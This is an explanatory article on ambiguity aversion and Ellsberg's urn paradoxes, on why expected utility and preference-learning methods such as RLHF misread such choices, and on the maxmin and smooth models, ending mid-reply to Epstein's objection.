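# Inferring human values from ambiguity-averse choices that expected utility cannot fit

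## What is ambiguity aversion, and why can expected utility not fit it?

Ambiguity aversion is a tendency to prefer known odds to unknown odds in a way that no single set of probabilities can justify. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the early 1960s, mostly with bets on coloured balls, though most uncertainty outside games of chance comes without agreed odds. It also matters for preference learning, a family of methods that use a computer to estimate what people want from their choices. These methods usually assume that people maximise expected utility, but ambiguity-averse people do not.

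### Ellsberg's two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg asked his readers to imagine two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 red and black balls, but the bettor does not know how many are red, and the number could be anywhere from 0 to 100. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is the colour the bettor chose, and nothing otherwise. Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix whether they were betting on red or on black.

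Either preference makes sense alone, since the bettor might suspect that the unknown urn is short of that colour. Together they are impossible to square with probabilities. Write P(red) and P(black) for the bettor's probabilities in the unknown urn:

- Known urn preferred for red: P(red) < ½
- Known urn preferred for black: P(black) < ½

Every ball is red or black, so the bettor's probabilities for the two colours in the unknown urn must add up to 1, which is impossible if both are below ½. The contradiction remains even if the bettor doesn't give each colour in the known urn a probability of ½. Those two probabilities must also add up to 1, so they cannot both be larger than the probabilities for the same colours in the unknown urn.

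A small minority of Ellsberg's respondents preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which leads to the same contradiction in reverse. He gathered these answers informally, but *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports that later experiments confirmed the typical pattern.

People can prefer the known urn even when they have some evidence about the mix in the other. Ellsberg also considered a bettor who has drawn four balls from the unknown urn, two of each colour. People would then pay somewhat more to draw from it, but still much less than they would pay for the known urn. Frank Knight, the economist who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921, had considered almost the same pair of urns and reached the opposite view. He thought that someone who didn't know the mix would in practice have to act as if the chances were equal.

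### Risk, ambiguity and subjective expected utility

The theory that these choices contradict is subjective expected utility, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. It has few parts. A state is a full description of how the uncertain matter turns out, which here means the colour of the ball. An act is anything the person can choose, written as a list of outcomes with one for each state, so that a bet on red is the act "$100 if red, $0 if black". Utility is a number U(x) for how much the person values outcome x. The person also has one personal probability distribution P over the states, and values an act f at

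SEU(f) = Σ P(s) × U(f(s)), summed over all states s,

and then picks the act with the highest total. Savage did not simply assume this formula. He proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as though they had such a U and such a P. An observer could then, in principle, work out both from choices alone.

In this theory, U represents the person's attitude to risk, meaning uncertainty with known probabilities, and P represents their beliefs. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money she receives. A fifty-fifty chance of $100 or nothing gives her an expected utility of ½ × 10 = 5, the same as $25 for certain, so $25 is her certainty equivalent for the bet. Economists call her risk-averse because this is less than the bet's average payoff of $50.

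Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Ellsberg described it as a quality of one's information that depends on how much there is, how reliable it is and how far the sources agree, and that affects one's confidence in any estimate of the odds. Risk aversion does not explain why people dislike ambiguity. If the woman with square-root utility thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, she values a bet on it at $25, the same as a bet on the known urn. Both bets offer the same two prizes, so her risk aversion lowers their value equally.

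### The three-colour urn and the sure-thing principle

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn and shows which of Savage's axioms ambiguity-averse choices violate. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

| Bet on | If red | If black | If yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
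| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People choose between betting on "red" and betting on "black", and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Very often they choose "red" and then "black or yellow", the two bets with known odds.

This violates what Savage called the sure-thing principle. His illustration, in *The sure-thing principle* (reprinted 2012), is a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant to the purchase. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy now, without knowing. The formal axiom says that if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the choice between them must not depend on what those shared outcomes are. In symbols, let (f, E;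 h) stand for the act that gives f's outcome if event E happens and h's outcome if it does not, and let ≽ mean "is at least as good as". Then for every event E and all acts f, g, h and h′:

(f, E; h) ≽ (g, E; h) if and only if (f, E; h′) ≽ (g, E; h′)

In the urn, E is the event "red or black". Let f pay on red and g pay on black, and let h pay $0 on yellow while h′ pays $100 on yellow. The left-hand side then compares "red" with "black", and the right-hand side compares "red or yellow" with "black or yellow". The condition therefore requires anyone who prefers "red" to "black" to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but the typical respondent prefers "red" in the first comparison and "black or yellow" in the second.

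The last column of the table shows why. Adding a prize on yellow to both bets in the pair changes which one has known odds. Black and yellow balls always total 60, so the bet on black now has known odds and the bet on red no longer does. Someone who cares whether odds are known therefore has a reason to consider the yellow column, but under the axiom that column cannot affect the choice.

The two-urn choices also violate Savage's axioms, and one can prove this without mentioning probabilities. Ellsberg imagined labeling each ball with its urn's name and pouring all 200 into one container. His argument, slightly shortened, is as follows.

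1. Suppose a person prefers a bet on known-urn red to a bet on unknown-urn red.
2. Add a $100 prize on known-urn black to both bets. By the sure-thing principle, a bet on any known-urn ball is better than a bet on "unknown-urn red or known-urn black".
3. A bet on any known-urn ball wins on 100 of the 200 balls, and so does a bet on any unknown-urn ball. If the person is indifferent between them, one can replace the other.
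4. Both bets now pay on unknown-urn red. Remove that shared prize, and the person must prefer unknown-urn black to known-urn black, which is the opposite of what people choose.

The replacement in step 3 relies on another of Savage's axioms, that the person can rank all acts in one consistent order. The two-urn choices therefore show only that the person violates this axiom, the sure-thing principle, or both. The choices in the three-colour urn violate the sure-thing principle directly.

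### Why no utility function removes the contradiction

A natural response is to look for a better utility function. Let u₁ be the utility of $100 and u₀ the utility of nothing. A bet that wins with probability p then has expected utility u₀ + p(u₁ − u₀). The two typical preferences in the three-colour urn become:

- "Red" over "black": (P(red) − P(black)) × (u₁ − u₀) > 0
- "Black or yellow" over "red or yellow": (P(black) − P(red)) × (u₁ − u₀) > 0

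P(yellow) cancels out. The two left-hand sides are the same number with opposite signs, so they cannot both be positive, whatever values u₁ and u₀ take. Changing the degree of risk aversion only changes the size of the gap between u₁ and u₀.

Suppose instead that the value of money depends on the colour, as it might for someone who thinks winning on black is unlucky. Expected utility is still a sum with a separate term for each colour, and both bets in a pair have the same yellow term, so it drops out of the comparison as before. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that such preferences always satisfy the sure-thing principle, so they cannot produce the three-colour pattern.

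Giving up expected utility but keeping the probabilities does not help either. People also depart from expected utility when all the odds are known, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953, and economists have built other models for those cases. In many of these models, the value of a bet still depends only on how probable each outcome is under a single distribution. A person who fits such a model and wants the $100 will take whichever bet is more likely to pay it. Choosing "red" then implies P(red) > P(black), and choosing "black or yellow" implies the reverse, so the part of the theory that fails is its assumption of a single distribution P.

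The older rules for deciding without any probabilities also fail to fit these choices. One such rule is to pick the option whose worst payoff is best. Every bet in the table has a worst payoff of $0 and a best payoff of $100, so anyone following that rule would be indifferent among all the bets. Yet Ellsberg found the choices deliberate and orderly, and some people kept to them after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. This is one reason theorists still argue over whether the pattern is a mistake.

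### How preference learning works

Preference learning infers an unknown reward function r (the field's usual name for utility) from observed choices. To do this, it needs a model of choice, which gives the probability of each possible choice for any candidate r. The learner then searches for the r that makes the observed choices most probable or, in Bayesian versions, updates a prior over reward functions with each choice. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes the algorithm's task as inverting a stated relationship between reward and behaviour, and notes that many reward functions may fit even when that relationship is correct.

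The usual choice model is the Boltzmann model, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default account of random choice in reinforcement learning. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that covers comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and even the act of switching a robot off. The probability of choosing option c is

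P(c) = exp(β × E[r(c)]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(c′)]), summed over all available options c′.

Here E[r(c)] is the expected reward of option c, and β measures how consistently the person picks better options. The person is equally likely to pick any option at β = 0 and almost always picks the best one when β is large. If two options differ by one unit of expected reward, the person chooses the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3.

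Much of the data for training language models consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two answers and marks the better one. With two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers fit r to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, then train the language model to earn a high average reward under r, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Only differences in reward affect the comparisons, so the data cannot determine the overall level of r.

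Inverse reinforcement learning works from behaviour over time, such as a driver's route or a demonstration for a robot. An action now changes what is possible later, so the learner scores action a in situation s by its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next situations s′

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, p gives the probability of each next situation, and V is the value of being in that situation. Q then replaces expected reward in the Boltzmann formula. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that economists had derived the same choice probabilities differently, by attributing the apparent randomness to factors the person can see but the observer cannot. The largest published application they know of learned route preferences from 110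 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### Where the expected-utility assumption enters

In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) list the expected-utility hypothesis as the second main assumption of preference elicitation, after the assumption that people have an ordering of preferences. In the Boltzmann formula, this hypothesis is the E inside the exponent. The learner averages reward over outcomes with a single probability distribution and only then allows for noise. In inverse reinforcement learning, p plays the same role. The noise accounts for people who sometimes fail to pick the option with the highest expected reward, but not for people who value options in some other way.

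For the three-colour urn, let d = β × (u₁ − u₀) × (P(red) − P(black)). Under the Boltzmann model, a person picks "red" over "black" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" with probability 1/(1 + e^d). To fit someone who always makes the typical pair of choices, both probabilities would have to be close to 1. But they add up to 1, so their product is at most ¼, which it reaches only at d = 0. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore d = 0, however many times the person repeats the same two choices. This estimate makes both choices coin flips, and implies that the person thinks red and black are equally likely, does not care about $100, or chooses at random.

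The model therefore treats a regular habit as noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism about cognitive biases in general, arguing that a learner with a fixed β treats every departure from the reward function as uniform random error, even when the departures are systematic.

The assumption is harder to spot when people compare finished answers, because r scores a piece of text, not a lottery. Suppose one answer recommends a treatment with well-documented odds and the other recommends one with unknown odds. If the rater dislikes unknown odds, r includes that dislike as though it were part of the treatments' value. Expected utility comes in afterwards, when developers train the model to maximise the average of r.

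How wrong a learner of this kind is about a person's values will depend on how strong the person's aversion is and which choices the learner sees. Even if a learner could separate what the person wants from what they believe and from how much they dislike unknown odds, an AI system choosing for that person would still have to act on the dislike or leave it out, and it is not obvious which the person would want.

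## How does Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin model explain these choices?

If no single probability distribution fits a person's ambiguity-averse choices, a set of distributions might. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) built a theory of choice on this idea in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They suggest that someone who knows too little about Ellsberg's second urn to settle on one prior will consider a set of priors. An ambiguity-averse person then judges each bet by the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set gives it.

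### Judging each bet by its worst prior

Write C for the set of priors. The maxmin expected utility of an act f is

MEU(f) = min Σ P(s) × U(f(s)), taking the minimum over all priors P in C,

and the person picks the act for which this number is highest. C is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, so a lowest value always exists. It is also convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two priors in it. If C holds only one prior, the formula reduces to subjective expected utility. If C holds every prior there is, one of them puts all the probability on the act's worst state, and the formula becomes the old rule of comparing worst payoffs.

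In one example, a bettor's utility is the number of dollars she receives. The probabilities her priors assign to drawing red from the unknown urn range from 0.35 to 0.65, and the prize is $100.

| Bet | Prior with the lowest expected utility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Either colour, known urn | All priors agree | $50 |
| Red, unknown urn | P(red) = 0.35 | $35 |
| Black, unknown urn | P(red) = 0.65 | $35 |
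| Half on red and half on black, unknown urn | All priors agree | $50 |

She prefers the known urn for both colours, as most people do. She values a bet on the unknown urn $15 less than a bet on the known urn, and this difference is her ambiguity premium. Her matching probability is 0.35, because she values a known 35% chance of $100 as much as either bet on the unknown urn. She evaluates the two colours with different priors, so her two matching probabilities of 0.35 do not have to add up to 1, and the contradiction from Ellsberg's example does not arise.

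The last row shows how hedging helps her. A half-and-half bet pays $50 on red and $50 on black, so it is worth 50p + 50(1 − p) = $50 for any prior p on red. She values a bet on either colour alone at $35 but the half-and-half bet at $50, because any mix of balls that lowers the value of one half raises the value of the other by the same amount. An expected-utility maximiser with linear utility who valued each single-colour bet at $35 would have to value the half-and-half bet at $35 too.

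The model explains the three-colour urn in the same way. Every prior gives red a probability of ⅓, but suppose the probability of black ranges from below ⅓ to above it. The worst prior for "black" is the one that makes black least likely, and the worst prior for "red or yellow" is the one that makes black most likely. The bets on "red" and "black or yellow" have the same value under every prior. "Red" is therefore worth more than "black", and "black or yellow" is worth more than "red or yellow".

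### The axioms

Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their formula from conditions on choices. In their framework, an act gives a lottery with known odds in each state, so acts can be mixed. The mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives f's outcome with probability α and g's with probability 1 − α, whichever state occurs. For example, mixing two bets with α = ½ could mean drawing the ball and then tossing a fair coin to decide which bet to pay out. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so ambiguity about the states does not affect it.

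Gilboa and Schmeidler state six axioms. In symbols, ≻ means "is better than" and ∼ means "is exactly as good as".

1. Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h then f ≽ h.
2. Certainty-independence: for all acts f and g, every *constant* act h and every α strictly between 0 and 1, f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h.
3. Continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
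4. Monotonicity: if f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every state, then f ≽ g.
5. Uncertainty aversion: if f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f for every α strictly between 0 and 1.
6. Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent among all acts.

The second and fifth axioms matter most for explaining these choices. In this framework, expected utility rests on a stronger independence axiom, which lets h be any act and implies the sure-thing principle. The bettor violates this axiom. She is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in the unknown urn. If each bet is mixed half-and-half with a bet on black, the bet on red becomes a hedge worth $50, but the bet on black is unchanged and still worth $35. The axiom would require her to be indifferent between the two mixtures as well.

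Gilboa and Schmeidler object that full independence ignores hedging. A constant act cannot hedge, so they keep independence for mixtures with constant acts. If the bettor mixes each bet, red and black, half-and-half with a sure $20, both mixtures are worth $27.50 and she is still indifferent between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler also argue that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

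Uncertainty aversion applies where hedging is possible, and requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either act alone. An expected-utility maximiser also satisfies this axiom, but she is always indifferent between the mixture and the original acts.

The built-in lotteries are convenient but not essential. In *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000) derived the same formula for acts that pay sums of money, using sequences of payoffs spaced at equal steps of utility instead of coin tosses. In their version, uncertainty aversion means that a person likes, or at least does not mind, smoothing utility across states, because smoothing leaves her less exposed to doubt about how likely each state is.

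### What the theorem fixes, and why a minimum appears

By the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if the maxmin formula represents those preferences for some utility function U and some closed, convex set C. U is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale. C is unique if the sixth axiom also holds.

The urn shows why only one set of priors fits. With two colours, C is a range of probabilities for red. The value of a bet on red gives the bottom of the range, and the value of a bet on black gives the top. Someone with linear utility who values these bets at $35 and $40 must have priors for red that range from 0.35 to 0.60. But the theorem assumes an observer who knows how the person ranks every possible act, far more than a preference-learning method observes.

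It may seem odd that such mild axioms lead to anything as specific as a minimum. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Among constant acts, certainty-independence is the same as ordinary independence. The standard theorem for known odds, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, therefore supplies U.
2. Every act is exactly as good as some constant act. Let a be the list of utilities that an act gives in the various states, and let I(a) be the utility of the equally good constant act.
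3. Certainty-independence implies that multiplying every utility in the list by a positive number k multiplies I by k, and that adding c to every utility adds c to I.
4. Uncertainty aversion implies that I(½a + ½b) ≥ ½I(a) + ½I(b). This is immediate if I(a) = I(b). If they differ, add a constant to one list until they match, apply the axiom, and take the constant away again. I is therefore concave.
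5. A concave function has a flat surface touching it at every point and never passing below it. Because of step 3, each of these surfaces is a weighted sum of the utilities in the list, with weights that add up to 1. Monotonicity rules out negative weights. The weights are therefore probabilities, and each surface gives the expected utility under one prior.
6. I touches one of the surfaces at every point and never rises above any of them, so it always equals the lowest. Collecting the priors gives C.

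With full independence, the inequality in step 4 would be an equality. The function I would then be a single flat surface, and C would contain a single prior.

### The kink

Suppose a ticket on the unknown urn pays r dollars if the ball is red and b dollars if it is black. Its value to the bettor is 0.35r + 0.65b when r is larger and 0.65r + 0.35b when b is larger. On a graph with r on one axis and b on the other, the tickets she finds exactly as good as a sure $50 form two straight lines that meet in a corner at r = b = 50. Starting from the corner, she wants about $1.86 more on one colour for every dollar she gives up on the other. An expected-utility maximiser with linear utility and a prior of ½ would trade dollar for dollar in both directions, so the equivalent tickets would lie on one straight line. Risk aversion would bend that line but would not put a corner in it.

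The corner affects how she trades. If she has nothing else at stake on the urn, she will buy a ticket that pays $1 on red for less than 35 cents and issue one for more than 65 cents, but she will do neither at prices in between. The effect does not fade at small stakes. She values a $1 bet on red at 35 cents instead of 50, the same 30% reduction as for the $100 bet.

Kinks like this occur wherever payoffs do not depend on the ambiguous states, even if they depend on something else. In the three-colour urn, the bet on "red" is risky but pays the same on black as on yellow, so it lies at a kink.

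C can also be recovered entirely from the kink. For an expected-utility maximiser, the probability of a state is the rate at which an act's value rises with the utility it gives in that state. There is no single rate at a kink, but *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) shows that the appropriate generalisation of a derivative, taken at a constant act, is the set C. For the bettor, the rate for red is 0.35 on one side of the kink and 0.65 on the other, and C contains every probability of red from 0.35 to 0.65.

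### Alpha-maxmin, Choquet and variational preferences

Always using the worst prior leaves no room for people who like ambiguity, or who dislike it less. A common extension is alpha-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of the worst and the best expected utility:

α × (lowest expected utility over C) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over C)

The weighting comes from Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1951 proposed averaging an option's best-case and worst-case utilities when the evidence is too sparse to assign any probabilities (*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, 2020). With priors from 0.35 to 0.65, a bet on red is worth $35 at α = 1, $50 at α = ½ and $65 at α = 0. Anyone with α below ½ would prefer the unknown urn for both colours, as a small minority of Ellsberg's respondents did.

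Different combinations of α and C can produce the same choices. The bettor could have α = 1 and priors from 0.35 to 0.65, or α = 0.8 and priors from 0.25 to 0.75, or α = 0.65 and every prior from 0 to 1. All three versions value every ticket on the two-colour urn identically, so no choice among such tickets could distinguish them. Reading α as a person's pessimism therefore requires some independent way of knowing C. Ghirardato and colleagues proposed axioms that would solve this problem, but with finitely many states these turned out to allow only α = 0 or α = 1.

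Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, point out that if C contains every prior, a bet on one colour is worth (1 − α) × $100 however many colours the urn might contain. But a person who treats all colours as equally likely would value the bet at $50 with two colours and about $33 with three, and no fixed α gives both values.

Schmeidler had earlier proposed the Choquet model, which uses a single measure of belief in which the weights of separate outcomes need not sum to the weight of their combination. In this model, the bettor gives red a weight of 0.35, black a weight of 0.35, and "red or black" a weight of 1. She values a ticket by giving the better colour its own weight and the worse colour the remainder, so a ticket paying $100 on red and $20 on black is worth 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 20 = $48, the same as in the maxmin model. The two models agree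 whenever the weights satisfy a convexity condition, but neither is a special case of the other. Choquet weights can describe a liking for ambiguity, which maxmin cannot, and some sets of priors do not correspond to any weights. One example is the set of all priors under which one state is at least twice as likely as another.

Variational preferences relax the sharp boundary of C. For every prior P, the person adds a penalty c(P) to the expected utility under P, then takes the lowest total. Less plausible priors have higher penalties, so they are less likely to determine the minimum. The maxmin model is the special case with no penalty inside C and an infinite penalty outside it. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) describes variational preferences for readers in machine learning, where some algorithms already guard against the worst distribution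 in a set.

A gradual penalty can make the ambiguity premium depend on the stakes. If the penalty is 166.7 × (P(red) − ½)², a $100 bet on red is still worth $35. But a $10 bet is worth $4.85, only 15 cents less than the matching bet on the known urn, whereas the maxmin bettor would take off $1.50. Certainty-independence rules this out because it requires preferences to stay the same when mixing bets with a constant shrinks the stakes. Someone who thinks ambiguity matters less when the stakes are small has a reason to reject that axiom.

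### Is the model too pessimistic?

The usual complaint about the maxmin model is that nobody should plan for the worst every time. Bariletto and colleagues mention the metaphor of a malignant Nature that picks the probabilities after seeing what the person has chosen, and a bettor who really believed this would seem paranoid. *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses reasoners who imitate the rule while maximising ordinary expected utility. They need strange priors to do so, and one of them has the name Paranoid Perry. (Such imitation is possible if, for example, the reasoner thinks that the contents of the urn depend on which colour she bets on. Ellsberg's contradiction assumes that they don't.)

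The complaint would be fair if C had to contain every prior that the person's information allows, but the axioms do not require this. They are conditions on preferences alone, and C is whatever set reproduces those preferences. The bettor's priors run from 0.35 to 0.65 because she values the bets at $35, even though she knows that the unknown urn could hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. If C contained every prior from 0 to 1, a bet on either colour would be worth nothing to her, and she would turn it down in favour of a sure cent.

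Gajdos and colleagues make this point formally. They observe that a person's information appears in the motivation for Gilboa and Schmeidler's model but not in the model itself, and they add it. In their version, people rank pairs, each made up of an act and the set of probabilities they have been given as possible. Under their axioms, a person starts from the full set of possible priors and shrinks it towards its centre:

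C = (1 − ε) × (centre of the possible set) + ε × (possible set)

The parameter ε, between 0 and 1, reflects the person's taste. At ε = 0 she uses only the central prior and maximises expected utility, and at ε = 1 she takes the worst case over everything possible. For the unknown urn, the possible probabilities run from 0 to 1, with ½ at the centre, so the bettor's range of 0.35 to 0.65 corresponds to ε = 0.3. Equivalently, she gives 70% weight to the central estimate and 30% to the worst case, a rule Ellsberg suggested in 1961.

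Because ε stays the same whatever information she has, this version also predicts how she would value $100 bets on the three-colour urn.

| Bet on | Every possible prior (ε = 1) | The bettor (ε = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $23.33 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $56.67 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Both columns give Ellsberg's pattern, but the first is hard to believe because "red or yellow" is worth no more than "red" in it, even though "red or yellow" also pays on yellow. In the second column, "red or yellow" is worth more.

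This answers the charge of paranoia, but it makes C harder to interpret. As Bariletto and colleagues note, the size of the set reflects both how much ambiguity a person faces and how much she dislikes it. Suppose a second bettor has learned that his urn holds between 35 and 65 red balls, and has ε = 1. His priors also run from 0.35 to 0.65, and he values each bet at $35. He would make the same choices between these bets and sums of money as the first bettor, who knows nothing about her urn. If she were then given an urn about which she knew what he knows about his, her priors would narrow to between 0.455 and 0.545, and she would value a bet on either colour at $45.50, while he would still say $35. An observer who had treated C as a record of what each of them knew would have expected them to value the bets equally.

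Ghirardato and colleagues argue instead that C represents the ambiguity a person perceives. They say that f is unambiguously better than g if mixing both with a third act never reverses the preference, and they prove that this happens exactly when every prior in C ranks f at least as high as g. (*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses the same agreement among priors as a standard of rational choice.) On this reading, the complaint about pessimism applies again, since nobody who perceives the same ambiguity could be more averse to it than a maxmin bettor. Whether the model is extreme therefore depends on how one interprets C, and one cannot tell which interpretation is right from choices over a single urn.

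They also acknowledge that their C can misrepresent how much ambiguity a person perceives. A person who notices ambiguity but does not react to it will appear to have a single prior. Because they attribute every violation of independence to ambiguity, someone who also violates the axiom when the odds are known, as Allais's subjects did, will appear to perceive more ambiguity than she does.

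## How does the smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji differ?

In the maxmin model, only the worst prior affects the value of a bet, however implausible the person finds that prior. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take all the priors into account. In their model, a person has beliefs about which prior is right. She transforms a bet's expected utility under each prior, then averages the results using those beliefs as weights. The transformation penalises spread among the expected utilities.

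### The formula

The value of an act f is

V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ( Σ P(s) × U(f(s)) )

The inner sum runs over states and gives the expected utility of f under prior P. The outer sum runs over priors.

U represents the person's attitude to risk, as in Savage's theory. The weights μ are a second-order belief, meaning a probability distribution over priors, and μ(P) is the probability she gives to P being the right prior. The function φ is increasing, and its curvature represents her attitude to ambiguity.

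Suppose a bettor's utility is the number of dollars she receives, and φ is the square root. She thinks the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. She values a $100 bet on red as follows.

1. The bet's expected utility is 20 under one prior and 80 under the other.
2. Their square roots are about 4.47 and 8.94, which average 6.71.
3. A sure amount x has the value √x, so the bet is worth 6.71² = $45. (This is exact, since (√20 + √80)² ÷ 4 = 45.)

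A bet on black is also worth $45. In the known urn, both priors give each colour a chance of ½, so a bet on either colour is worth $50. She therefore prefers the known urn for both colours, as Ellsberg's respondents did. If she thought that the chance of red was either 0 or 1, the average of the square roots would be (0 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5, and the bet would be worth $25. Her ambiguity premium would rise from $5 to $25, although the average chance of red is ½ in both cases.

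### What the shape of φ does

When φ is concave, the average of φ over several values is never more than φ of their average. In the example, the square roots of 20 and 80 average 6.71, and the square root of 50 is 7.07. Spreading out the expected utilities while keeping their average the same therefore makes a bet less attractive. Klibanoff and colleagues define ambiguity aversion as a dislike of such spreads and prove that a person is ambiguity averse exactly when φ is concave. A convex φ describes the minority who prefer unknown odds.

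With a linear φ, only the average expected utility matters. The bet on red is then worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 80 = $50, which is its expected utility under a single prior of ½. The same holds for any act, so a person with a linear φ chooses like a subjective expected utility maximiser, even if she has several priors in mind.

The maxmin model is the other extreme. Suppose φ(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means stronger ambiguity aversion. With priors of 0.2 and 0.8, the bet on red is worth $45.57 at α = 0.01, $26.91 at α = 0.1 and $20.69 at α = 1. As α grows, the lowest expected utility dominates the average, and the value approaches the $20 that a maxmin bettor would pay. In this limit the weights μ don't matter, as long as none of them is zero.

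### Separating belief from attitude

Klibanoff and colleagues present the model's main advantage as separating belief (μ) from attitude toward ambiguity (φ), which the maxmin model combines in its set C. In the smooth model, someone who learns more about the urn changes her μ but keeps her φ. Two people with the same information can share μ and differ in φ. If one person's φ is a concave transformation of the other's, that person is more ambiguity-averse.

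In a draft of the same paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) derive the formula from three assumptions about choices.

1. Among lotteries with known odds, the person maximises expected utility, which reveals U.
2. She also maximises expected utility when she bets on which prior is right, though perhaps with a different utility function, v. These bets reveal v and μ.
3. She treats an ordinary act as if it were a bet on the priors. Under each prior, this bet pays the certainty equivalent that the act would have if that prior were known to be right.

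The function φ is defined as the function that turns U into v, so it is concave exactly when v is more risk-averse than U. Ambiguity aversion then means being more cautious about which prior is right than about a lottery with the same odds. For example, several experts may disagree about a venture's chance of success. Their manager might think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, yet trust that figure less than a known 20% chance in a lottery.

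The other advantage they claim is that indifference curves need not have kinks, so economists can use ordinary calculus to find the best choice. Without a kink, ambiguity also matters little for small bets, unlike in the maxmin model. If the bettor with the square-root φ already has $50, a $1 bet on red is worth 49.96 cents to her, almost the same as a bet on the known urn.

### Epstein's objection

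Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, objected to the assumption that people maximise expected utility when they bet on priors. His thought experiment has two urns. The label urn holds three balls, one marked r and the other two marked b or g in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball from it, and the label determines what goes into the colour urn:

- r: one red, one blue and one green ball
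- b: one red and two blue balls
- g: one red and two green balls

People can bet on the label or on the colour of a ball then drawn from the colour urn. Epstein argued as follows.

1. The label urn is a small copy of Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Ambiguity-averse people should therefore prefer "r" to "b", and "b or g" to "r or g".
2. Each label fixes the odds in the colour urn, so a bet on the label is a bet on which prior is right.
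3. The model assumes expected utility for such bets, so it rules out this pattern.
4. Yet people know less about the label urn. They know nothing about how b and g divide, whereas the chance of drawing blue from the colour urn is at least 1/9. If ambiguity aversion were stronger for one urn, it should be the label urn.

A variation challenges the model's separation of belief from attitude. The label urn now holds 90 balls, 30 of them marked r. In scenario I the person knows only this, and in scenario II she also learns that at least 20 balls are marked b and at least 20 are marked g. She should value a bet on blue more highly in scenario II, because it is less ambiguous. But in both scenarios b and g are equally attractive and r is worth the same, so μ gives each label a weight of ⅓. If U and φ describe the person, they do not change either, so the model gives the bet on blue the same value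 in both scenarios. That value is $21.59 with the square-root φ and a $100 prize.

The model can fit the intuitive choices only if φ changes, but φ was supposed to stay the same for a given person. Epstein concluded that economists were not justified in estimating φ from urn experiments and then using it to explain financial markets, as several had done.

Epstein also imagined telling her that the label urn has the mix described by μ. This should not change her beliefs or tastes, so in the model she would still prefer red to blue. But she would now face a compound lottery, a lottery whose prizes are lotteries, and multiplying out the probabilities gives each colour a chance of ⅓. He argued that the model therefore ties ambiguity aversion to a mistake in handling known probabilities.

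### The reply

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that Epstein had described the states too coarsely. His states were the three colours, and each of his priors corresponded to one label. Information about how many balls are marked b rules out none of those states or priors, so it cannot change μ.

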